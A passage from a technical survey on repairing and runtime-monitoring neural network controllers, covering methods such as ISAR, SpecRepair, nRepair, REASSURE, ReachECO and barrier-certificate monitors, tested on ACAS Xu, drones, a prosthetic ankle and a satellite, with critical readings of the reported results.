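Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, look for the cause of a failure in the controller's outputs rather than its weights. They list its outputs for different inputs and search for a change to this list that would have prevented the violation. They then replace the controller with one that produces the changed outputs.

Language models can now diagnose some faults directly. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), the model Fable made ten independent attempts to diagnose and repair a network that steers a tractor. From one recorded run, all ten identified that the wheels lag behind the steering command, which makes the tractor swing from side to side. Correcting the weights was much harder. Only two of the ten attempts repaired the network without simulation, and three made it worse. Both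 language models in the study succeeded when they had feedback from a simulator, and Fable's repaired network failed on 1 of 512 new paths.

### Repairing without losing what worked

AutoRepair and ContrRep both accept a network that breaks some successful runs if it repairs more than it breaks. ISAR, the method of Lu and colleagues, avoids such breakage as far as it can. It divides the possible starting states into small regions and uses a verifier, which requires the plant's equations, to prove which regions are safe. It then tries to repair the failed regions, starting with those that have the highest average robustness scores.

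For each failed region, ISAR makes random changes to the weights and looks for a high value of

(average score in the failed region) + λ × (average logarithm of the scores in the protected regions)

The logarithm falls steeply as a protected score approaches zero, so the search tends to avoid changes that bring a safe run close to failure. The constant λ sets the strength of this effect. ISAR also rejects any change that makes a sampled run from a protected region fail. Once ISAR repairs a region, it protects that region too.

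In one test, a simulated underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. ISAR repaired 81.4 per cent of the failed regions in that test and 23.5 per cent in the other test, which used the mountain car. No region lost its proof of safety in either test. Every other retraining method in the comparison, including the minimally deviating repair of Zhou and colleagues, either lost some proofs or repaired no failures.

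The search does not guarantee this result. Verification is slow, so ISAR runs the verifier only before and after the repair and relies on sampled runs in between, which means a protected region could still fail the final check. Computing time also grows with the square of the number of regions, and the underwater vehicle already needed 2,000 regions for a starting position that varied by only 10 metres and a heading that varied by only 20 degrees.

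Two papers from November 2026 limit the damage by restricting where the controller can change. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) deals with obstacles that appear after training. In one test, retraining the controller and its certificate from scratch took 25 minutes for the first new obstacle and failed for each of the next four. Repairs confined to the area around the obstacle succeeded all five times, each taking 14 to 68 seconds.

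*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, which calculates the states the closed loop can reach. When this calculation fails to show safety, ReachECO changes the controller's output only for inputs the calculation has encountered. Unlike AutoRepair's cycle of patching and rerunning, ReachECO is proven to terminate. But an initially unsafe controller may need many of these local changes, and both the calculation and the search become much harder as the number of state variables grows.

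## Repairing the network against a written specification: SpecRepair

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) starts from a written rule that the network's outputs must obey for every input in a given range, whereas AutoRepair and the related methods start from failed runs. The tool searches for inputs that break the rule and retrains the network on them. It then runs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no such input is left. All of this happens before the network goes into service.

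### Forty-five networks that steer around other aircraft

The main test uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a large table of recommended manoeuvres, called advisories, and researchers later trained 45 neural networks to reproduce an early version of that table in a thousandth of the space. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and takes five inputs, which are the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network applies.

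The outputs are five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Verification researchers had already written ten safety properties for these networks. Property 2 applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 kilometres) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The network must then not give "clear of conflict" the highest score, because that would rank it as the worst of the five options even though the intruder is slow and far away.

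### Turning the rule into a number

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues convert each rule into a satisfaction function f, which is negative exactly where the network breaks the rule. For property 2, with y₁ as the score for "clear of conflict", the function is

f = max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁

If "clear of conflict" scores 14 and the four turns score 9, 11, 10 and 13, then f = 13 − 14 = −1, a violation. For a rule with several parts, f takes the largest value among parts joined by "or" and the smallest among parts joined by "and". STL robustness works the same way, but it scores a whole trace instead of a single decision.

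A global optimisation algorithm then looks for the input with the lowest f in the permitted range. It only needs to run the network, so the network's internal design doesn't matter. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared three such algorithms on property 2 and chose SHGO, which found the most serious violations. They let it keep searching for the minimum instead of stopping at the first negative value, because serious counterexamples led to more successful repairs. The search can still miss a violation, so finding none doesn't prove that the network meets the specification.

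### A penalty that doubles

To remove the counterexamples, SpecRepair resumes the network's training with extra terms in the loss:

ordinary loss + Σ μᵢ max(0, −fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the satisfaction function at counterexample i. The penalty is zero if the network satisfies the rule there and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. Each weight μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles whenever the network still violates the rule at counterexample i after a round of training.

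Suppose a counterexample has f = −1, and raising f by s adds 1.5s² to the ordinary loss. Training then minimises 1.5s² + μ max(0, 1 − s). With a penalty weight of μ = 1, the minimum is at s = 1/3, which leaves f at −0.67. With μ = 2, f rises to −0.33. With μ = 4, it reaches zero and the violation is gone. By starting with a small weight, the repair loses no more accuracy than it has to.

Another standard way to impose a constraint is a logarithmic barrier, which would add −t log f to the loss for some small positive t. This term grows without limit as f falls towards zero, so the optimiser never crosses the line. But it needs a starting point that already meets the constraint. At f = −1 the logarithm does not exist, and the faulty network has a negative f at every counterexample. ISAR, the repair method of Lu and colleagues, can use a logarithm because it applies it only to protected regions,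 where the scores are already positive. (This kind of barrier is an optimisation device. It keeps a calculation within limits and proves nothing about a plant's states, unlike a barrier certificate.)

The penalty disappears as soon as f reaches zero, so a repaired input can end up right at the limit while nearby inputs still break the rule. SpecRepair therefore has to search for violations again after each retraining. A logarithmic barrier would keep repaired inputs some distance from the limit.

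### The final proof

When the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier called ERAN tries to prove that the network follows the rule for every input in the range. If ERAN finds a counterexample, retraining resumes. If ERAN stops without an answer, SpecRepair aborts. The verifier usually has to run only once.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, proved that this cycle always ends for linear models and single neurons, but may not end for networks with an unlimited input range. For networks with a limited input range, such as ACAS Xu, they could not prove either that it always ends or that it may not.

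They also showed why the choice of counterexample matters. Suppose the model θ − x must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and the repair keeps θ as small as possible. The correct repair is θ = 1, which takes one step if the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1. But a verifier that may return any counterexample could produce 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, always below 1/2. Each repair would raise θ only enough to fix the latest one, so the process would never finish. This problem did not appear in their experiments. Stopping at the first counterexample usually made the repair of ACAS Xu networks faster, because finding the worst one took too long.

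A monitor could also supply counterexamples. If it logs the network's inputs and outputs during operation, a program can later compute f for each logged pair and use every input where f is negative in the retraining. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues did not test this, but their retraining step would accept such inputs unchanged. This approach works only for rules about single decisions. A recording of a near-collision doesn't show which advisory was wrong, so AutoRepair has to search for better actions before it can retrain.

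### Twenty-eight repairs, all of the same rule

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared four tools on 36 repair cases, with a three-hour limit per case. One of them, DL2, adds logical rules to the training loss but does not prove that the trained network follows them. Another, minimal modification, uses a verifier to compute the smallest change to the weights that is enough to repair the network.

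| Tool | Repaired | Failed | Verifier undecided | Out of time | Median accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | – | 10,832 s |

The training data for ACAS Xu are not public, so accuracy here means the share of sampled inputs for which the repaired network gives the same advisory as the original. The median does not reflect one outlier, a network with an accuracy of 14.5 per cent after SpecRepair's repair. Its scores changed no more than those of the other networks, so the figure may be an error. The median time is also uncertain, because a breakdown in the paper's appendix gives 300 seconds instead of 573. Most of the 300 seconds is verification, which takes a median of 265 seconds, compared with 13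 for retraining and 6.5 for the search.

Every successful repair in the table concerned property 2, which restricts only which advisory ranks last, while the aircraft follows the one that ranks first. No tool repaired the three other cases, which include rules about the advice the aircraft follows. Property 7, for example, forbids strong turns while the aircraft will remain vertically separated for a long time.

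The tools' ranking also depends on the task. For a network that classifies small photographs, DL2 repaired all 100 cases and SpecRepair repaired 88, but SpecRepair's repaired networks were more accurate (69.6 per cent compared with 61.8 per cent).

### nRepair: a switch in front of patched copies

nRepair comes from Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*. It splits the rule's input range in half repeatedly until a verifier can prove the rule for a part or the part is too small to split. For each unproved part, it makes a copy of the network and fixes the outputs of a few neurons, about three on average, until the verifier can prove the rule there. During operation, a switch checks which part an input belongs to and sends it to the matching copy. All other inputs go to the original network.

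The preparation is offline, as with SpecRepair, but the switch has to run with the controller. The switch can also act as a monitor. Dong and colleagues repaired 98.5 per cent of the parts in their own tests on ACAS Xu, and they suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls in an unrepaired part.

The 87.6 per cent accuracy in the table probably understates how closely nRepair matches the original network. Property 2 covers about 8 per cent of the range of distances and 5 per cent of the range of each speed, or about 0.02 per cent of all inputs. nRepair changes nothing elsewhere, so it could disagree with the original network on at most about one in 5,000 inputs drawn evenly from the whole range. The comparison must have drawn its samples from a much smaller region or tested the copies without the switch. Dong and colleagues measured 97.5 per cent agreement on inputs from within the rule's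 range, excluding those that had broken the rule.

### A correct answer to each question, and still a collision

A verifier's proof covers the network's output for each input, but whether the aircraft avoid each other also depends on how they move and on what the network advises a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop of network and aircraft using the unrepaired networks. They assumed favourable conditions: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and a drone that follows every advisory at once.

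They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which turned the networks into large lookup tables. They then started from all near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. Whenever a path reached a point outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, they replayed it with the original networks and no rounding.

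The search usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, a slow drone turned as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get out of the way. In a more worrying case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's relative direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input scale.

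Random testing rarely finds such cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant altitude separation, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions. When the separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, or one in about 21 million encounters.

A proof that took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases showed that no near-collision was possible with rounded inputs and a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The guarantee failed at slightly lower speeds, and a near-collision was found at 964 feet per second.

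These results show that repairing property 2 does little to prevent collisions. The property applies only to drones flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, which is inside the speed range that Bak and Tran proved safe. All the near-collisions they describe lie outside that range. nRepair changes nothing outside the property's range, so it would remove none of them. SpecRepair changes all the weights, so it might remove some or add others, and its verifier would not detect either change.

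### Provable edits to a small region

SpecRepair's retraining can alter the network's output anywhere. Other methods compute the edit to the weights directly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, change a single layer. They make two copies of the network, one that determines which neurons are active and one that computes the values. Changing a layer in the value copy affects the output linearly, so a standard solver can find the smallest change that corrects all the chosen inputs, or prove that no change to that layer can correct them all.

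REASSURE, the method in Fu and Li's *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), leaves the weights unchanged and adds a small patch network. ReLU neurons pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so a network built from them is a linear function in any region where the same neurons are active. REASSURE relies on this property.

Fu and Li illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and must produce an output between 0 and 2. In the region where both of its neurons are active, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). Adding 0.25 − 1.25x₁ in that region lowers the output at this corner to 2 and keeps it at 0 at the lowest corner, (0.2, 0.4). The patch printed in the paper, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, also corrects the output at (1, 1) but lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) to −0.3, which is below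 the allowed minimum. A second part of the patch network fades the correction to zero just outside the region, so outputs in distant regions are unchanged.

Fu and Li compared REASSURE with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method on a simplified version of ACAS Xu, where the network broke a rule about nearby intruders in 87 linear regions. Both methods repaired all 87. Accuracy fell from 97.9 per cent to 97.8 per cent with REASSURE and to 85.6 per cent with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method. But each REASSURE patch adds about 66 parameters, so the 87 patches add about 5,700 to a network that had 3,000.

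### A prosthetic ankle

In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) repaired a network that controls a powered ankle prosthesis. The network takes the angles and speeds of the upper and lower leg as input and outputs the ankle angle. Majd and colleagues set limits on this angle and on how fast it may change, and defined combinations of ankle and thigh angle that the network must avoid.

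The method adjusts one layer to keep the ordinary training loss as low as possible while enforcing the limits as hard constraints at 150 recorded inputs. The solver either satisfies all the constraints or reports that it can't. The guarantee covers only those 150 inputs. Changing only the last layer was not enough for two of the three kinds of limit. On separate test inputs, the method corrected 93 to 99 per cent of the violations and caused new ones in less than 0.2 per cent of previously safe inputs. Ordinary retraining did about as well on the two simpler limits but corrected only 76 per cent of the forbidden combinations.

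REASSURE did badly on the rate-of-change limit. It corrected 19 per cent of the violations and created new ones for 85 per cent of the safe inputs. Fu and Li's theorems assume a fixed output range, but here the range depends on the previous ankle angle.

A healthy volunteer then walked on the prosthesis for 10 minutes, and the repaired networks kept within the limits on angle and speed of change. The test was meaningful because the device's weight produced strides unlike those in the training data. However, a few lines of code that clip the network's output would enforce both limits for every possible input. The advantage of repair is that the network learns to work within the limits. The test also did not measure whether the wearer was less likely to stumble, which depends on the closed loop.

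A follow-up, *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024), begins to address that question. It uses a learned predictive model in the repair and applies the method to robot collision avoidance as well as the prosthesis.

### Provable repair of the closed loop

Much of the recent work on provable repair still concerns single outputs. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), for example, repairs networks that treat people differently because of a sensitive attribute. Its repairs extend to as much as 93 per cent of the input space.

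ReachECO, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, is the clearest advance for controllers because its proof also covers the plant's motion. When some of the reachable states are unsafe, the method searches for a different action in the previous step. If no action helps, for example because a car is already too close to a wall to stop, the method goes back another step and searches for an action that still leaves a safe way to continue. Corrections for different dangers may require different actions in the same state, so a solver then combines all the corrections into one controller.

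In a cruise-control test, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit a car ahead that keeps a constant speed. This took about 19 seconds per controller when ReachECO was given only the definition of a collision. Fine-tuning with STLGym, a tool that rewards a controller for meeting an STL requirement, took longer, and none of the five resulting controllers was safe in every test run.

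In another test, a simulated car had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs, but ReachECO could not prove it safe. Changing the action in 39 small cells of the state space made a proof possible. The car almost never entered some of these cells in the test runs. They may contain rare faults that the runs missed, or the calculation may have been too cautious.

The proof requires the plant's equations, or at least reliable limits on how far the state can move in one step. It also requires a controller that gives a single fixed action in each cell of a finite grid, as the networks in ReachECO's tests were designed to do. An ordinary network would meet this condition if engineers rounded its inputs, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu, but ReachECO did not test such networks.

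## What a certificate adds: the drone and satellite experiments

ReachECO can prove that a repaired controller keeps the plant safe as it moves, but only if engineers know the plant's equations. Without the equations, they can still train a barrier function alongside the controller and check on observed runs whether the function meets the conditions for a certificate. Yu and colleagues built two monitors that make this check and compared them with a plain monitor, which is given only the set of unsafe states.

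### Checking the barrier at every reading

Their certificate policy monitor (CertPM) raises an alarm at a state in any of these cases:

- The state is unsafe.
- The barrier value B is negative.
- B is non-negative but falls faster than the certificate conditions allow.

For the last check, the monitor estimates B's rate of change by dividing the change between two readings by the time between them, then adds B. If the sum is negative, the monitor triggers the alarm. This check needs no plant equations, but the monitor has to wait for the next reading. The estimate's error shrinks with the sampling interval, but the maximum error depends on how fast the plant can move, which is unknown in a black-box setting.

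Suppose a car drives towards a wall from 60 metres away at 20 m/s, never brakes, and sends a reading every 0.1 seconds. If B is the gap minus the stopping distance of 25 metres, B falls by 20 per second. The conditions allow this only while B is at least 20, so the gap must be at least 45 metres. CertPM raises its alarm when the gap is 42 metres, 0.85 seconds before the last moment when braking can prevent the crash. A plain monitor raises its alarm on contact. The disadvantage is that CertPM would raise the same alarm even if the network was about to brake fully at 30 metres and stop safely.

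The early warning is possible because the formula for B contains the car's braking rate. A barrier learned from data may encode such facts incorrectly.

CertPM is also stricter than the safety theorem, which requires B to be negative at unsafe states but allows negative values at safe ones. If a run starts with B at or above zero and later reaches a negative value, B must have fallen too fast on the way, so the proof failed at some state before the flagged one.

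A certificate also lets a monitor check stability, which a plain monitor cannot do. The certificate here is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and must keep decreasing until the system reaches the goal. If it fails to decrease at even one step, the proof does not hold. Yu and colleagues trained a Lyapunov function for a drone. After a repair based on 25,000 monitored runs, the function decreased as required 91.3 per cent of the time, up from 83.1 per cent.

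### Estimating the time left

The predictive policy monitor (PredPM) estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state, B could become negative, or B could start to fall too fast. For each estimate, it searches for the acceleration, within a fixed limit, that would make this happen soonest. The result is a worst case, unlike a Taylor forecast, which extrapolates the recent motion.

For example, a car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s that can accelerate at 3 m/s² could hit the wall in 1.36 seconds, while the barrier B could become negative in 0.18 seconds. With a warning threshold of half a second for both estimates, only the barrier-based one would trigger an alarm.

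PredPM needs a limit on acceleration, so it requires some knowledge of the plant. It also uses gradient descent to search for the fastest route, and if the search misses that route, PredPM can overestimate the time left.

The printed rule raises an alarm if an estimate of the time left exceeds its threshold, so it would warn when danger is far away. Elsewhere, Yu and colleagues describe raising an alarm when the time left is below the threshold, and their results fit this description. Raising all three thresholds increased the number of violations found from 146 to 1,000, whereas under the printed rule it could only have reduced that number.

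### From flagged states to new weights

Both monitors supply states for retraining. The algorithm sorts the flagged states into three groups, each with its own penalty:

- Starting states, with penalty max(−B, 0).
- Unsafe states, with penalty max(B, 0).
- States where B is non-negative, with penalty max(−r − B, 0), where r is the rate of change of B.

A flagged state where B is negative belongs to none of these groups if it is neither a starting state nor unsafe, so the algorithm as printed drops it. CertPM's strict rule therefore produces extra alarms but no extra training data.

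At a gap of 44 metres, the car has B = 19 and r = −20, so the third penalty is 1. Braking at 0.4 m/s² would reduce it to zero, but so would raising the barrier by 1 around that state. Training adjusts both networks, so a lower penalty does not always mean a safer controller.

*SABLAS* (Qin, Sun and Fan, 2022), which describes the method that produced the original drone and ship controllers, points out that only the third penalty depends on the controller's action. Reducing this penalty requires information about how a different action would have changed the next state, which a recording does not contain. SABLAS calculates the penalty from the observed next state and uses an approximate plant model to determine in which direction to change the action. The model can be a network fitted to recorded data. The repair program of Yu and colleagues extends the SABLAS code, so it probably needs such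 a model too, even though the monitor does not.

### A drone among 1,024 others

In the main experiment, a simulated delivery drone had to reach its destination without hitting any of 1,024 other drones on fixed routes. Its controller and barrier received the drone's own state and the states of the eight nearest drones. Each run lasted up to 120 seconds, with a reading every 0.1 seconds. Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 runs, retrained the networks and measured the results on 50 further runs. The percentages below are shares of time.

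| Controller | Violations found | Drone safe | B non-negative | B not falling too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Repaired with plain monitor | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Repaired with CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| Repaired with PredPM, lowest count | 146 | 99.06% | 100.00% | 90.11% |
| Repaired with PredPM, middle count | 355 | 98.67% | 100.00% | 90.12% |
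| Repaired with PredPM, highest count | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

All the repairs made the drone safer, and those that used the barrier helped most. Over a full run, the average time in the unsafe set fell from 7.2 seconds to 4.1 with the plain monitor and to 1.0 with CertPM. The published rates don't show how many runs contained a collision, since an average of one second could come from a brief collision in every run or from 52 seconds in the unsafe set in one run out of 50.

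The differences between CertPM and the three PredPM settings are too small to interpret from 50 runs and one retraining each.

The repaired barrier B is not a valid certificate. It was non-negative 100.00 per cent of the time, including the 0.87 per cent when the drone was in the unsafe set. It therefore classified those collisions as safe, although a valid barrier must be negative at unsafe states. B also still fell too fast more than 9 per cent of the time, so the repair was unfinished by the method's stopping rule. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for the repaired controller.

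### Was the plain monitor a fair opponent?

Yu and colleagues do not say which loss they used to retrain the controller after plain monitoring. If they used the same three penalties, the plain monitor was at a large disadvantage, because it collects only unsafe states and the penalty on unsafe states trains only the barrier. An unsafe state could affect the controller only if the barrier wrongly gave that state a non-negative value. If they used a different loss, the comparison mixes the effects of the loss and the monitor.

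The violation counts are also puzzling. At the original controller's rates, 1,000 full runs would contain about 72,000 unsafe readings and 156,000 with a negative B, far more than the 878 and 548 violations reported. The reported numbers may be counts of runs instead of readings, since the highest is exactly 1,000. Even then, CertPM could not have found fewer violations on the same runs, because it flags everything that the plain monitor flags. Either the two monitors were used on different runs, or the program kept only some of the flagged states. The table therefore doesn't show that using a barrier produces more useful examples with fewer alarms.

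The starting controller also favoured the barrier-based monitors, because SABLAS had already trained it together with a barrier. Engineers would first have to train a barrier for a controller trained in another way. Yu and colleagues recommend their method for controllers that are already safe at least 90 per cent of the time.

A fairer test would give both monitors the same runs, the same number of training states and the same loss, and repeat the retraining several times. It would also include a simple monitor that records the states in the last few seconds before each collision. Much of CertPM's advantage may come from collecting states from which the drone could still avoid the collision, and a recording provides those without a barrier function.

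### A safe ship with a faulty barrier

The second experiment simulated a ship on a river with 32 other ships. The controller was already safe nearly 100 per cent of the time, but its barrier often violated the certificate conditions. Yu and colleagues retrained only the barrier, first on 15,000 monitored runs and then on another 20,000. Violations in 50 test runs fell sharply.

This repair made the barrier describe the ship's behaviour more accurately, which could reduce false alarms later. It did not make the ship safer, because the controller stayed the same. Before the repair, CertPM would have raised many alarms about a ship that almost never came to harm. The original drone barrier had the same problem. It fell too fast more than half the time, although the drone was safe 94 per cent of the time.

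Yu and colleagues used the alarms only to collect training data, not to stop or steer a vehicle, and they leave use during operation to future work. Their evidence that the warnings come early is one plotted run per vehicle, in which PredPM predicted a negative barrier value before it predicted an unsafe state. They do not report how often PredPM's warnings are right.

### What fifty clean runs would prove

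Even if all 50 test runs had been free of collisions, they would have proved little. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 50, p is 5.8 per cent. A controller that crashes in one run out of 18 would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing the test. To show that failures occur in fewer than one run in a million, engineers would need about three million runs without a failure. At two minutes per drone flight, that would take more than 11 years of flying, and they would have to start again whenever they retrained the controller.

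A valid certificate needs no such count, but somebody has to prove it.

### Proving the certificate a few seconds ahead

Henzinger, Yu and a third colleague later looked for a compromise. They prove the certificate conditions during operation, but only for states that the system could reach soon. Their monitor needs the plant's equations and limits on the controller's actions, but not access to the controller.

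They justify this with the grid comparison described earlier. With 100 points along each side of a six-dimensional space, a full check needs a trillion points, while a check along one path needs about 100.

Nobody knows the future path, however, so the monitor has to check a whole region around it. The grid needs 10⁶ points if this region is a tenth as wide as the state space in every dimension, and 30⁶, or 729 million, if it is three tenths as wide. Much of the saving therefore disappears as the monitor looks further ahead and the region widens.

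The monitor is sound if a positive verdict at time t guarantees that the certificate conditions hold along the actual run until time t + h. The horizon h is the time that a fail-safe needs. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The predicted region contains the actual path.
- The verifier gives the correct answer for every region.
- Each check finishes before the next reading arrives.
- Engineers have verified the first moments of the run in advance.

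Each check must cover h plus two sampling intervals, because the monitor takes up to one interval to compute a result and then uses that result for another interval. If a car needs 2.5 seconds to stop (h = 2.5 seconds) and sends a reading every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 2.7 seconds.

### A satellite approaching another

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite that had to approach another one without leaving a safe corridor. The state consists of the satellite's relative position and velocity. At each control step, the monitor works as follows:

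1. It expands a cone of all the states that the permitted thrusts could produce within the horizon.
2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the satellite is safe for now, whatever the controller does.
3. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B = 0.
4. It checks the certificate conditions around that point. The barrier is a ReLU network, so it is linear in each small piece of the state space, which makes the check fast.
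5. It continues with neighbouring pieces of the boundary inside the cone and triggers a fail-safe if any of them breaks the conditions.

The second step requires no certificate. The barrier matters only once the cone touches the unsafe set, and the guarantee is weak there because the printed conditions contain the controller's action, which the monitor cannot compute. From the thrust limits alone, the monitor can check whether every permitted action keeps B from falling below zero. Passing that test would prove safety, but few systems could pass it near the boundary. The monitor can instead check whether at least one permitted action keeps B from falling below zero, but the network might not choose that action. The description does not make clear which test the monitor uses.

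| Barrier network | Full proof offline | Average online check, 20-second horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, 50 s | 4.1 ms |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, 253 s | 8.2 ms |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after 2 hours | 4.0 ms without an alarm, 7.8 ms with one |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Fault found in 6 s | 4.4 ms without an alarm, 8.9 ms with one |

In all the overhead tests, the average check took less than 16 milliseconds per step, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. But the soundness proof requires every check to finish in time, and an average does not show how long the slowest took. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks may take longer near the edge of the safe region, where the cone meets many pieces of the boundary. They suggest running several checks in parallel if one takes too long.

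For the two small networks, online checking eventually takes more computing time than the full proof. The checks for the smallest barrier take 4.1 milliseconds per step, so they reach the full proof's 50 seconds after about 21 minutes of flight. For the next barrier, the checks match the full proof's computing time after about 51 minutes. The full proof covers all later flights without further computation, as long as the controller and the plant stay the same. Online checking is more useful for the eight-layer barrier, for which the full proof produced no result. Better offline tools, such as the linear bounds of Vertovec and colleagues, should reduce the number of such cases.

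Looking further ahead gives the fail-safe more time, but with a faulty barrier it also causes many more alarms. Henzinger and colleagues do not report how many of the satellites that triggered an alarm would have left the corridor, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

### When chance moves the plant

The plant is deterministic in both experiments, so a single step in which B falls too fast shows that a condition has failed. With random disturbances, the certificate limits only the average change, and a single bad step may be due to chance. Giacobbe and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind CertPM, developed a monitor for this case in 2026. It requires limits on how much the certificate can change in a step, but no model of the deployed plant. Like the monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, it multiplies a running score at every step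 and raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

One example is a robot that climbs a hill in small steps and may slip backwards at each one. The certificate allows it to slip in 25 per cent of steps. The monitor sets a value λ before each step, then multiplies the score by 1 + 0.75λ if the robot slips and by 1 − 0.25λ if it moves forward. If the robot slips every time, a λ of 0.5 triggers the alarm after 10 steps. If the slip rate rises only to 30 per cent, the alarm takes about 470 steps on average, even with the best fixed λ.

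Their experiments show similar delays. In a simulated building whose heating lost 12 per cent of its power, the best version of the monitor detected the fault in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 readings. With an 8 per cent loss, it needed 3,043 readings. This version gives more weight to earlier readings from similar states, which helps when the certificate fails in only part of the state space. Two versions without this weighting detected neither fault. When a controller's commands were 5 per cent too weak, every version missed the fault in more than half the runs.

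Such a monitor can detect a worn part or a change in the environment, but it will often be too slow to prevent a sudden accident. In the robot-arm test in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, stopping the arm at the alarm reduced the number of faulty runs that left the safe region from 83 to 19. In some of those 19, the arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

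That result also required a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to 27 per cent. With the standard threshold, 40 runs left the safe region. The experiment compared the barrier only with having no stop, so it does not show whether the barrier works better than a simple alarm near the edge of the workspace.

### Guarantees and costs

The table compares the monitors with a full proof. "Barrier test" stands for the two statistical methods for random plants.

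| Method | Knowledge of the plant | Preparation | Cost per step | Time of alarm | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain monitor | None | Define the unsafe states | Negligible | At the violation | Reports only violations that have occurred |
| TPM | None | Define a safety function | About 1–2 ms | Up to the chosen horizon ahead, 0.5–1 s for the race car | An error bound, if limits on the motion are known |
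| CertPM | None for monitoring | Train a barrier | One barrier evaluation | When a condition fails, often before the violation | None for future states |
| PredPM | A limit on acceleration | Train a barrier, set three thresholds | A gradient search, time not reported | Adjustable | None |
| Barrier test | None, or limits on the certificate's change | Train a barrier | 0.43 ms on the robot arm | After enough evidence, from tens to thousands of steps | A limit on false alarms but not on missed violations |
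| Online verification | Equations and action limits | Train a barrier | Under 16 ms on average | Up to the chosen horizon ahead, at most 20 s in the tests | A proof for the horizon, if its assumptions hold |
| Full proof | Equations and the controller | 50 s to over 2 hours for the satellite, may fail | None | No alarm needed | A proof for all time, if the equations are right |

TPM and CertPM need equally little knowledge of the plant. CertPM also requires a trained barrier, which can account for facts such as stopping distance that a short extrapolation leaves out. No experiment described here runs both on the same system, so their detection and false-alarm rates are not directly comparable.

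### Restoring a proof after a change

Engineers who know the plant's equations can repair a certificate and prove it again. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* does this for new obstacles, changing the barrier and controller only in a box around each obstacle.

The barrier network outputs a weighted sum of the values from its second-to-last layer. If the earlier layers stay fixed, all the certificate conditions become linear inequalities in the weights of that sum. A standard solver can look for weights that satisfy them at every point of a grid, with a margin that covers the states in between. If no such weights exist, the method also adjusts the controller inside the box, and if that fails, it retrains both networks there. Finally, it checks that the old and new barriers fit together wherever the system can enter or leave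 the box.

The box must be the right size. In two benchmarks, the repair failed when the box was 40 per cent smaller than the default and required local retraining when it was 40 per cent larger. The first new obstacle can also take a long time to handle, more than 15 minutes for a simulated pendulum. Later obstacles took about a minute and a half because the method could reuse the first repaired barrier.

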